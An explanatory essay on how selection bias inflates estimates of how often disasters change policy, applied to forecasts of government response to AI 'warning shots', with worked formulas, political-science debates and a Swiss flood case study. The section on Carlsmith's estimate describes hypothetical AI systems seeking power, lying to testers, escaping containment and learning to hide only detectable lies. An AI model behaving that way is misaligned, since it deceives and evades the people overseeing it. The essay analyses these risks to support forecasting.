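# Selection bias in estimating how often disasters change policy

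## What a focusing event is and which number forecasters want from it

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time and that may push an issue onto the government's agenda. Earthquakes, oil spills and reactor accidents are the usual examples. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1980s to help explain why governments take up some problems and ignore others for decades. People who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence have since turned to the same events to estimate how likely governments are to act if an AI system does serious damage.

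Forecasters can estimate how often disasters change policy by listing past disasters and dividing the number that changed policy by the total. The result is a base rate, the share of a defined group of past cases in which an outcome occurred, and forecasters use it as a starting point. The estimate can be wrong if the list is not a fair sample of what happened. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. In the study of disasters it has several sources, some in how events are chosen and some in how "changed policy" is defined.

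### Birkland's definition

The term "focusing event" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on interviews with people in American health and transport policy. Kingdon used the term loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly caught on, and a policymaker's personal experience, as Thomas Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

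Birkland, also a political scientist, kept only the first of the three, because only a disaster or crisis happens at a time and place that researchers can record. His book *After Disaster* (1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It gives a five-part definition of a focusing event, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*, a paper Birkland co-wrote.

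First, the event is sudden, like an earthquake and unlike crime or unemployment, which officials usually notice through statistics that worsen over months. Second, it is relatively rare. Third, it does harm or reveals "the possibility of future harms". Birkland therefore studied Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, although it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Fourth, the actual or possible harm falls on a definable area or on a "community of interest", a group with a shared stake. Kingdon contrasts plane crashes, which kill many people in one place at one moment, with road deaths, which come a few at a time all over the country, even though flying is safer. Last, policymakers and the public learn of the event almost simultaneously, which gives the industry or agency involved little chance to settle the matter quietly first.

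DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 does not meet these conditions, although it took over the agenda of Congress and the press. Experts had expected a pandemic, the harm built up over a long period, and the pandemic had no geographical boundary. Other scholars apply the concept more broadly, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example.

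Birkland's full term is *potential* focusing event, and the word "potential" matters when counting them. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that nobody can tell how much attention an event will command until its effects have played out, for which he allowed about two years. The five features are visible at the time, but whether policy changed is known only later, and an analyst who includes policy change in the definition makes the count circular. The tanker *Exxon Valdez*'s 1989 oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also seize attention, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that they do not often change policy. Both the spill and the shootings are potential focusing events, so both belong in the total.

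### Policy windows

Kingdon explained the difference by picturing policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which experts and advocates have often worked out years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. Policy can change when somebody joins the three streams during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. The people who join them are policy entrepreneurs, whom DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as individuals who spend considerable time, energy and resources pursuing a change to the agenda.

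A disaster directly affects only the problem stream. It can change the public mood, but someone still needs a proposal and the votes to pass it. Kingdon therefore says that focusing events need accompaniment. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The American right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and the attacks created an opportunity to pass them. The other streams were less favorable after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. People blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, but Congress has little power over most of these. It ended up legislating on two matters it could act on, harsher criminal penalties and money for school security and violence prevention.

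A focusing event may or may not open a policy window. Signé (2026) reviews this literature in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* and lists three factors that Birkland found to matter: whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms were clear, and whether organised groups were ready to mobilise. Signé also distinguishes between an issue reaching the agenda and a policy being adopted, which casual accounts conflate. An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a new policy, because adoption needs a second alignment of conditions, in which party numbers and veto powers matter more.

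The share of past disasters that changed policy is an average over very different political situations, including some where legislators had a bill ready and a sympathetic majority, and some where they had neither. As a forecast for a serious AI accident, this average may therefore be too low if legislators have workable proposals ready when the accident happens, and too high if they have none.

### Where the number enters an AI risk estimate

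Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known worked estimate of AI risk that depends on such a number. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

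| Premise | Probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% |
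| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. These figures are from April 2021. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. He never claimed much precision for these estimates. When he used low and high guesses for all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

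None of the six premises is specifically about how governments react, but premises 4 and 5 both depend partly on it. Carlsmith writes that he expects "a good number of warning shots" before AI failures reach the trillion-dollar scale, so premise 4 can hold only if people have not responded to them adequately. He gives a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, but this also reflects that the systems' abilities may be limited and that everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. On premise 5, he says the world might respond effectively after damage on that scale, though he thinks this is far from certain. Readers therefore can't tell from his 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5 how likely he thought a government response was.

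Carlsmith says more in his chapter on correction, by which he means noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. He uses "warning shots" for cases in which fairly weak systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or obtain resources without permission, and people catch them. He wants these to come early, when the systems are easier to control and there is time to learn, but he thinks it overoptimistic to rely on them. Recognising a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may end up with one that avoids only the lies people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging what they can get away with, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers will continue despite the warnings, because they think the risk is small or the reward is large. He compares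 this to climate change, which was still unsolved when he wrote, although the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

He is more hopeful about what follows a large and visible failure. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and a frightening enough incident could bring globally coordinated bans that would otherwise be out of the question. He cites humanity's "track record" of holding back from technologies. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power use in countries like the United States, nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans.

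Carlsmith's argument uses no other history, and he computes no rate from these examples. He does not say how many nuclear accidents there were or how many left policy unchanged, and he describes the examples in a footnote as his current impression. Cloning is not a case of response to a disaster, since by his account the reasons for restraint were mainly ethical. The 65% and the 40% are judgements informed by a few remembered cases that point in different directions. A historical response rate would be an attempt to replace them with something firmer.

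Such a rate would fit some warning shots better than others. Carlsmith counts a system lying to its testers inside a laboratory as a warning shot, but the lie has no victims and the public may never hear of it, so it could easily fail Birkland's last condition. The warning shots in Ryan Kidd's 2022 forum post *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* are closer to focusing events, because they signal a coming existential risk in a "widely broadcasted manner". Kidd asked whether one can infer how governments would respond from how they responded to COVID-19 and Hiroshima.

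### The response rate and the remaining risk

Suppose a forecaster assembles n potential focusing events and finds that a defined policy response followed k of them. The response rate is

r = k / n

If 8 of 20 events led to a response, r is 0.4. To turn this into a statement about risk takes a second quantity, e, the fraction by which a response reduces the danger. An e of 1 means that the response removes the risk entirely, and an e of 0 means that it achieves nothing. After a warning event there are then two possibilities. With probability r governments respond and the risk falls to (1 − e) times its initial level. With probability 1 − r they do not, and it stays where it was. The average of the two is

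remaining risk = initial risk × (1 − r × e)

With an initial risk of 10%, r at 0.4 and e at 0.5, for instance, the remaining risk is 8%.

Only the product of r and e matters, so a forecaster can define a response broadly or strictly, as long as both numbers use the same definition. Counting every hearing and press release as a response gives a high r but a low e, because most hearings prevent very little. Counting only strict, well-enforced laws gives a low r and a high e. Taking r from the broad definition and e from the strict one is a mistake because it makes the product too high.

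The value of e also need not be positive. After September 11, the US government moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security and turned its attention to terrorism. Birkland argued in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that this emphasis badly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, though he says FEMA's decline began before the attacks. Because the damage he describes was to the handling of natural disasters, the case does not prove that e was negative for terrorism. It does show that a large policy response does not necessarily make a country safer.

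The initial risk has to be the risk in a world where nobody responds. Carlsmith's 5% is unsuitable because he already lowered his probabilities for premises 4 and 5 to account for the chance that people react, so multiplying it by (1 − r × e) would count the same reaction twice. The formula also assumes that a warning event occurs before the catastrophe, which Carlsmith's worry about increasingly capable systems puts in doubt, and it handles only one event at a time. DeLeo and colleagues, in *During Disaster*, cite research which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, but that experience accumulated over several does. If that is right, the fifth accident of a kind is more likely to change policy than the first, and a single r does not distinguish between them.

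The analyst has to choose k and n, because neither can simply be looked up. The total depends on which events go on the list. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collections of AI incidents built on different definitions capture different events. The AI Incident Database includes cases where a system caused harm or nearly did, while AIAAIC, another public repository, includes events that only had the potential to cause harm. The European Union's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for outcomes such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The total also depends on how many events are missing from every list because nobody recorded them.

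The numerator, k, depends on what counts as a response. Signé's two hurdles give two different rates, one for reaching the agenda and a lower one for adoption, and even a new statute may only send more money to existing programmes. Some changes might also have happened without the disaster. Birkland cites the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that the American civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe killed the industry.

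Finally, the forecaster must choose a reference class, the set of past events similar enough to an AI disaster to include in the calculation. Kidd used a pandemic and an atomic bomb as comparisons, while Carlsmith used nuclear reactors, cloning and climate change. The choice shapes forecasters' expectations before they count any events, because the reaction to climate change has been slow for a century, whereas the nuclear power industry shrank.

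## How remembering only the events that changed policy inflates the response rate

An analyst who lists past disasters usually begins with the ones they remember or find in histories of regulation. Disasters that led to a law are more likely to be remembered and to appear in those histories, so they make up too large a share of the list, and the estimated response rate, k / n, is too high.

### The selection formula

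Let r be the true response rate among all potential focusing events. An event enters the list with probability a if policy changed afterwards and with probability b if it did not. Out of N events, rN led to a response, and the list catches raN of them. The other (1 − r)N led to nothing, and the list catches (1 − r)bN of those. N cancels, so the share of responses on the list is

listed rate = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

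If 10 of 100 disasters changed policy, the true response rate is 10%. If an analyst's list includes 90% of the disasters that changed policy but only 10% of those that didn't, it will have nine of each. Half of the 18 listed disasters changed policy, so the analyst will report a response rate of 50%.

The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Dividing the listed responses by the listed non-responses gives

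listed odds = (a / b) × true odds

The fraction a / b is the selection ratio, s. An event is s times as likely to enter the list if policy changed as if it did not. In the example, s is 9 and the true odds of policy change are 1 to 9, so the odds among listed events are even.

Because the error depends only on the ratio of a to b, a more thorough search does not necessarily reduce it. An analyst who starts from 1,000 disasters, with a at 9% and b at 1%, gets the same 18 cases and the same 50%. Doubling both probabilities doubles the length of the list but does not change the error. A longer list can mislead more, because it narrows the margin of sampling error around the wrong number.

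| True response rate | Listed rate if s = 1/3 | Listed rate if s = 3 | Listed rate if s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 8% | 43% | 69% |
| 40% | 18% | 67% | 86% |

The bias inflates low rates by a larger factor than high ones. A ratio of 9 multiplies a true rate of 5% by more than six, but a true rate of 40% by only about two. If b is zero, the listed rate is 100% for any r above zero, so the list can't be used to estimate r. A ratio below 1 makes the estimate too low.

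Overestimating the response rate, r, makes the remaining risk look too low. The remaining risk is the initial risk times (1 − r × e), where e is the fraction of the risk that a response removes. If the initial risk is 10% and a response halves it, the true r of 10% leaves a risk of 9.5%, while the 50% estimated from remembered events leaves 7.5%. The analyst therefore expects governments to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk when they would remove only 0.5.

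### How cases without a response drop out

Memory is one cause of the inflated rate. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are easier to recall, but famous and dramatic things are also easier to recall. In one of their experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names, with 19 very famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Those asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 people asked instead whether the recording contained more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the very famous names, even though it had fewer names.

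These figures fit the formula. Here a is 65% and b is 42%, so s is about 1.5, and famous names made up 59% of the names people recalled, compared with 49% of those they had heard. The list was short, and people had only just listened to it. Decades of forgetting could well produce a larger ratio for disasters, though we can't tell from the experiment how large.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an imaginary clinician who hears a patient say he is tired of life and judges the risk of suicide by recalling earlier patients. Those who attempted suicide are easier to remember than depressed patients who never did. Nearly all the suicidal patients who come to mind were severely depressed, so the clinician concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, although only a minority of depressed patients do. An analyst makes the same mistake if he concludes that most disasters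 lead to safety laws because most of the safety laws he can think of followed a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman write that they know of no reason to think political analysts are less prone to such errors.

Written histories produce the same bias even in readers who forget nothing. A historian of American oil-spill law who works back from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 will find the *Exxon Valdez*, but will miss any spill after which Congress did nothing. *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of King, Keohane and Verba's textbook on research design (1994), gives a parallel example from the historian Charles Tilly. Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, so scholars who compared England, France and Spain to learn how states form were studying only a few survivors. The chapter's remedy is to start with the units of 1500 and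 follow each one forward. For disasters, this means starting with the events and then looking up what governments did.

Even a researcher who studies everything that survives can inherit the bias. King, Keohane and Verba mention European scholars who underrated early African art because much of it was wood and had rotted, while stone sculpture from elsewhere lasted. A disaster that led to a law leaves behind hearings, reports and the law itself. One that led to nothing may leave only some newspaper stories. (Harmful events that nobody recorded at all are a separate counting problem.)

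The third cause is how "focusing event" was defined. According to Birkland, Kingdon developed the idea by asking the people he interviewed how issues had gained prominence, and gave the name to things that had pushed them up the agenda. On that usage an event that pushed nothing up the agenda hardly counts as a focusing event, so b is close to zero, and the share of focusing events that reach the agenda is close to 100% by definition. This didn't matter for Kingdon's purpose, which was to explain how issues rise, but it makes the term unsuitable for counting how often events raise them. His interviews also show how quickly disasters fade from conversation. All the mentions of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a DC-10 crash in Chicago that year and a mid-air collision in San Diego late the year before.

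Later writers sometimes include policy change in their description of focusing events. Birkland quotes a 2016 review of research on Kingdon's theory that lists "notable focusing events" which raised attention and "recognizably preceded policy change", including September 11, Three Mile Island and Columbine. A sample of those three events would give a response rate of 100%. The term "warning shot" can lead to the same error. If the term covers only events that made officials take a larger danger seriously, accidents that officials dismissed are left out of the count.

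### The dispute in political science

Political scientists call this practice selecting on the dependent variable, which is the outcome a researcher wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, complained that it was one of the most durable conventions in comparative politics, the study of how countries' politics differ. She added that few students remembered why their statistics courses had forbidden it.

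Geddes's first example is the claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars reached this conclusion because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew rapidly while their governments kept tight control over workers. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where unions were illegal or under complete government control, or where workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries, slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for 7% of the differences in growth in that sample, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

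Geddes's second example is closer to an estimate of the response rate. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) used the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to argue that foreign military pressure helped to bring revolutions about. Geddes looked for Latin American countries with the kind of villages and landowning class that Skocpol's theory requires. She started from defeats in war that involved invasion or lost territory, rather than from revolutions, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years. One did after only one of the eight defeats, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. A reader of case studies of revolution might overestimate the one-in-eight rate and think that severe military threats usually end in revolution.

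King, Keohane and Verba turned the warning into a rule that researchers should choose cases so that the outcome can vary. They write that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also considers cases that turned out differently. Samples that include only some of the variation, they say, usually make a cause look weaker than it is. In their illustration, each accounting course adds about $10,000 to business students' starting salaries, but a study of only graduates earning at least $100,000 would put the gain at about $5,000. A researcher who knows about this bias can treat the estimate as a lower bound.

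The lower bound applies to the strength of a cause, whereas the response rate r is the frequency of an outcome, and a list that over-represents events with responses pushes r up. Estimating r is a descriptive inference. King, Keohane and Verba say that deliberately choosing some cases with high outcomes and some with low ones may help with causes, but is "useless for making descriptive inferences about the dependent variable".

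The selection formula shows why. Suppose governments respond to 50% of disasters when a bill is already waiting and to 10% when there is none. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so a waiting bill multiplies the odds by nine. A list with s at 9 turns these odds into 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, or 90% and 50%. Both rates are now far too high, yet the waiting bill still multiplies the odds by nine, because s enters both sides and cancels. A biased list can therefore be right about which conditions help and badly wrong about how often governments act. (The cancellation fails if a waiting bill also affects whether an event reaches the list, apart from its effect on policy.)

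Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted that selection bias was common and potentially serious but thought the critics had gone too far. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had expressly excluded the Mexican and Bolivian revolutions, both of which Geddes counted in her test. The theory's failure in Latin America might therefore mean only that revolutions there have other causes. On labour repression, they pointed out that choosing only fast-growing countries should weaken the link between repression and growth, but Geddes found a stronger link among the East Asian countries than in the wider sample. They also questioned her treatment of Chile and Argentina, where they thought earlier labour unrest had contributed to the crises that slowed growth. They expected the wider comparison of more advanced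 economies to show a substantial positive link if it used different coding and included three more East Asian countries.

These objections weaken Geddes's examples more than her principle, but they do make it harder to choose which cases to add. Collier and Mahoney ask researchers to say which contrast makes the outcome interesting and to add the negative cases that belong to that contrast. Someone studying fast growth needs slow-growing countries, but not necessarily all of them. Similarly, a forecaster could lower r as far as he liked by counting every burst pipe and minor flood, but r would then be the correct rate for a group of events that nobody cares about.

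Collier and Mahoney also considered whether studying each case in great detail could make up for a biased selection. Qualitative researchers often trace events inside a case step by step, which gives them many observations from a single country or crisis. Collier and Mahoney value this method but conclude that it does not solve the problem. If nine of 18 listed disasters changed policy, better histories of all 18 still give a rate of 50%. Researchers who study extreme cases closely also risk finding an unusual combination of causes and assuming that it operates everywhere. Birkland, for example, attributes much of the *Exxon Valdez* spill's influence to pictures of oiled wildlife in a place Americans thought of as pristine, which broadcasters could by then send out live. He may well be right, but learning how much such pictures matter in general would require studying disasters that produced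 them and did not change policy.

### What a list of successes is good for

Studies of successful reform are still useful. Geddes herself calls studies of this kind ideal for working out the details of how something comes about, and Collier and Mahoney defend them at more length. One of their arguments goes back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing cases that share an outcome and eliminating any supposed cause that some of them lack.

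Studying only the disasters that changed policy works well for testing necessary conditions. Take the claim that Congress never passes a major safety law after a disaster unless experts had already drafted a proposal. A single law without an earlier proposal refutes it, and disasters that led to no law have no bearing on it. Passing the test proves less, because if experts always have a proposal ready, there will be one whether or not a law follows.

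Collections of case studies can also inflate the response rate if they mostly include crises that led to reform. At the end of *Recalibrating risk*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which regulatory change typically did follow a crisis. They say their main question was how regulators change course, not whether they do. They add that some crises produced no significant change, and suggest American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. They also quote an earlier study by Carpenter and Sin, who found the belief that crises spur regulation so widespread that it "remains virtually unexamined". A forecaster can learn a good deal from the book about what happens between an accident and a new rule, but dividing its reforms by its crises would give a rate near 100%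 that reflects only how the editors chose the cases.

One success is enough to prove that a response is possible, and much of the discussion of AI warning shots relies on this kind of proof.

### Lists of precedents for AI

Writers on AI governance often cite the same few precedents, among them Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. A reviewer might reasonably choose cases from this set because they are well documented and readers already argue about them, and might also make sure that the outcomes differ. Chernobyl, for instance, led to two international conventions within five months, while Three Mile Island led to none. Such a review can suggest why the outcomes differed, but it can't provide a response rate. The sample reflects whatever selection earlier writers made, and choosing for varied outcomes fixes the rate in advance, at 50% if the reviewer picks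 two successes and two failures.

Discussion of the pandemic shows selection in both directions. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) appeared in October 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. Much of the debate in the comments was about COVID-19, particularly governments' failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The argument was that if a pandemic could not bring about that ban, an AI accident was unlikely to bring about something more difficult.

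Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that COVID-19 is a single example and that governments can be incompetent at one task and competent at a harder one. He asked for research into the three best examples of government action, judged by their competence and their similarity to the risk from advanced AI. He suggested the Y2K bug and the ban on biological weapons. Another commenter, LawrenceC, added the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals, the taboo on chemical weapons and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

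Kokotajlo's question deliberately selects on the outcome, since it asks only for competent responses. That is legitimate for his purpose, because he was arguing against something close to a claim of impossibility, and a commenter called Mau explained how one example defeats it. Governments have kept nuclear proliferation fairly slow, which was probably harder than restricting gain-of-function research because states have had much stronger reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. This shows that governments can succeed at a harder task even after failing at an easier one.

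However, an example proves only that something is possible under the same conditions. LawrenceC replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop proliferation and had enough leverage over smaller states to do it. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and concluded that things are easy to ban when hardly anyone wants them. Many people want advanced AI very much. Several of the examples also weren't responses to a focusing event. Programmers knew the date of the Y2K problem in advance, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of r.

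Two commenters offered probabilities anyway, neither based on a count of past events. Kokotajlo suggested perhaps a 10% chance of getting governments to behave sanely about AI risk, especially with warning shots. Thomas Larsen gave about an 80% chance that civilisation would put more resources into AI safety and become more cautious after a warning shot, though he was thinking mainly of AI researchers rather than governments.

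### Which way a particular list leans

People remember notorious failures as well as famous reforms, so a list that draws on fresh grievances can have s below 1. The COVID-19 debate, for example, began from a failure that everyone taking part had lived through. Research on military deterrence has long had this problem. King, Keohane and Verba cite Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who objected that scholars were studying acute crises, in which deterrence had already partly failed. Where a threat had worked early, no crisis occurred and nobody wrote a case study, so a success rate calculated from acute crises is too low.

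A list that includes a few well-known failures can still overstate the response rate. In the example of 100 disasters, ten changed policy, and nine of those ten are on the list. If ten of the 90 failures are as notorious as Hurricane Katrina, the list might also include nine of them, but only four of the 80 obscure ones. It would then have 22 entries and look balanced, because it has more failures than successes. Its response rate would be 9 out of 22, or 41%, about four times the true figure. The missing cases are mostly accidents that killed some people, changed nothing and dropped out of the news.

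Successes can be obscure too. LawrenceC suggested in the same thread that many of the sensible things large governments have done are not salient. Imagine another 100 disasters, 40 of which led to some official action. Ten of the 40 produced a famous law, and nine of those are on the list. The other 30 produced an obscure change, such as a revised inspection manual, and three of those are on the list. The remaining 60 disasters led to no response. Of these, 30 became scandals, and 27 of those are on the list. The other 30 did not become scandals, and three of those are on the list. The list therefore has 42 entries, 12 of which led to official action, so the listed response rate is 29%, while the true rate is 40%.

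King, Keohane and Verba advise researchers who cannot avoid selection bias to work out its direction and, if possible, its size. To do this, researchers need to know how each case reached the list, since cases from a history of legislation and cases from an angry forum thread bias the estimate in opposite directions. They also need to know what counts as a response. In the last example, the list understates how often governments do something after a disaster, at 29% instead of 40%. But it overstates how often they pass a new law, since nine of the 42 listed disasters led to one (21%), compared with ten of all 100 disasters (10%).

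## How to count the harmful events that could have changed policy

An analyst who starts from records of harm, such as river gauges and accident registers, can count the denominator of the response rate, r, without relying on memory. Someone must still decide how severe an event must be to count, which places and years to cover, and when to treat two events as one. In one set of Swiss floods, different choices give response rates from 17% to 100%.

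### Thirteen floods in Switzerland

Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, asked why some floods change policy and others do not. They identified the policy changes and the floods of 1848 to 2020 separately before trying to match them.

To find policy changes, they reviewed the constitutional articles, laws, ordinances and strategies on flood risk. They looked for paradigm shifts, meaning changes in policy goals and not only in policy instruments, and found three. In the 1870s, the federal government took over responsibilities from local and regional authorities and set common engineering standards for whole river catchments. A 1991 law put land-use planning ahead of engineering works. From the late 1990s, officials moved to "integrated risk management", which combines flood control with other aims such as water protection.

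They counted a flood only if it reached level 4 or 5 on the official five-level danger scale and was of a size that occurs on average once in 30 to 100 years or more rarely. It also had to affect at least five of Switzerland's 26 cantons (member states) at the same time or cost more than 500 million Swiss francs (CHF). They counted at most one flood a year, reasoning that over such a long period, floods in quick succession amount to a single reinforced event.

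Thirteen floods qualified. Glaus and colleagues judged that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, caused a paradigm shift, which gives a response rate of 3 out of 13, or 23%. They call only these three "focusing events", but in Birkland's terms all 13 are potential focusing events. Treating the floods as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 54%, so the rate is imprecise even if every judgement behind it is right.

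Some of those judgements are debatable. The law that completed the first shift dates from 1877, nine years after the 1868 flood but only one year after another large flood in 1876. The third shift was under way by 2001, when federal offices published a new guideline, four years before the 2005 flood. Glaus and colleagues did not count the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 as having changed policy because the decision to give rivers more space had come earlier, and a similar argument could be made about 2005. Without 2005, the rate falls to 2 out of 13, or 15%.

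### What set the three floods apart

The three floods that shifted policy were also the three most expensive. If the shifts had followed floods at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 286. But the researchers also looked at deaths and the number of cantons affected, and the chance that the three floods would rank highest on at least one of the three measures is up to three times as high.

The match also depends on how they converted old francs into modern ones. The 1868 flood cost CHF 13.74 million at the time. They used an estimate that adjusts this for the rise in construction wages, multiplying it by about 105 to get CHF 1,436 million. With a multiplier below about 68, the 1868 flood would rank behind the 1978 flood, which cost CHF 930 million and did not change policy.

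A flood's death toll had no clear relation to whether it led to a paradigm shift. The floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005 led to shifts and killed 50, eight and six people, while those of 1910 and 2000 killed 27 and 16 without causing one. Geographical reach did not matter much either. The 1868 and 1987 floods each affected five cantons, whereas the 2007 flood affected 22 and left the existing approach in place.

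To measure attention, Glaus and colleagues counted articles in four German-language Swiss newspapers in the year after each flood, relying on an earlier study for 1910 to 2005. They also counted the proposals and questions about flooding from members of parliament in the next two sessions. Only the 2005 flood stood out on either measure. The 1987 flood led to a new law without unusual coverage, and after the 1868 flood the government, not parliament, pushed for change. This may be partly because the cantons are mainly responsible for flood protection, and federal officials handle the rest as a technical subject. The finding may not apply to more contested fields, but it shows the risk of building a list of events from headlines. A list of Swiss floods that made big national news would contain 2005 and little else, and would put the rate of policy change at 100%.

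Prepared advocates mattered more. Before the 1868 flood, the Swiss Forestry Association had long argued that deforestation made floods worse, but officials ignored it. The flood put this argument on the agenda, and hydraulic engineers let the association take the lead. Before the 1987 flood, environmental groups, fishers and some officials had spent decades promoting more natural rivers, against opposition from farmers, landowners and municipalities. By the 2005 flood, four federal offices were already working towards integrated risk management. Glaus and colleagues conclude that such advocates have to be in place before the flood.

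Advocates were not enough to change policy, however. The environmental coalition was already active in 1978, and that year's flood strengthened the case for mapping risk zones, but the Spatial Planning Act of 1979 did not include it. Glaus and colleagues also identified the coalitions largely from later histories, whose writers knew which campaigns had succeeded and may have given the successful ones more space.

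### Setting the severity threshold

The table ranks the 13 floods by damage. The last column gives the response rate if an analyst counts only that flood and the more damaging ones.

| Flood | Damage (CHF million) | Deaths | Cantons | Paradigm shift | Response rate down to this flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2,800 | 6 | 16 | Yes | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 1868 | 1,436 | 50 | 5 | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) |
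| 1987 | 1,270 | 8 | 5 | Yes | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 1978 | 930 | 9 | 13 | No | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 1876 | 826 | No data | 13 | No | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 1993 | 735 | 3 | 2 | No | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 1910 | 584 | 27 | 21 | No | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 2000 | 560 | 16 | 4 | No | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 1999 | 552 | 4 | 8 | No | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 2007 | 375 | 1 | 22 | No | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 2013 | 79 | 2 | 7 | No | 3 of 11 (27%) |
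| 2011 | 62 | 0 | 6 | No | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 2014 | 27 | 0 | 6 | No | 3 of 13 (23%) |

With a threshold of CHF 1 billion, 3 out of 3 floods shifted policy. For these floods, the threshold sets b, the chance that an event without a response enters the list, to zero. An analyst who chose the threshold after seeing which floods shifted policy has selected on the outcome, just like someone who lists only famous reforms. This is true even if the threshold is a round number and the analyst can argue that only very costly floods resemble the disaster they have in mind.

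The analyst may still be right that costlier floods are more likely to change policy. But that is a claim about causes, and three floods are too few to estimate a rate. Even if only 37% of billion-franc floods led to a policy change, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all three did.

The threshold should match the size of the event the forecaster wants to predict. Someone forecasting the response to an accident that kills a dozen people needs past accidents of about that size. It helps to write the threshold down before looking up any outcomes, so that the rate doesn't influence the choice. It also helps to report the rate at several thresholds, as in the table, so readers can see whether it changes a lot, for example from 23% to 100%.

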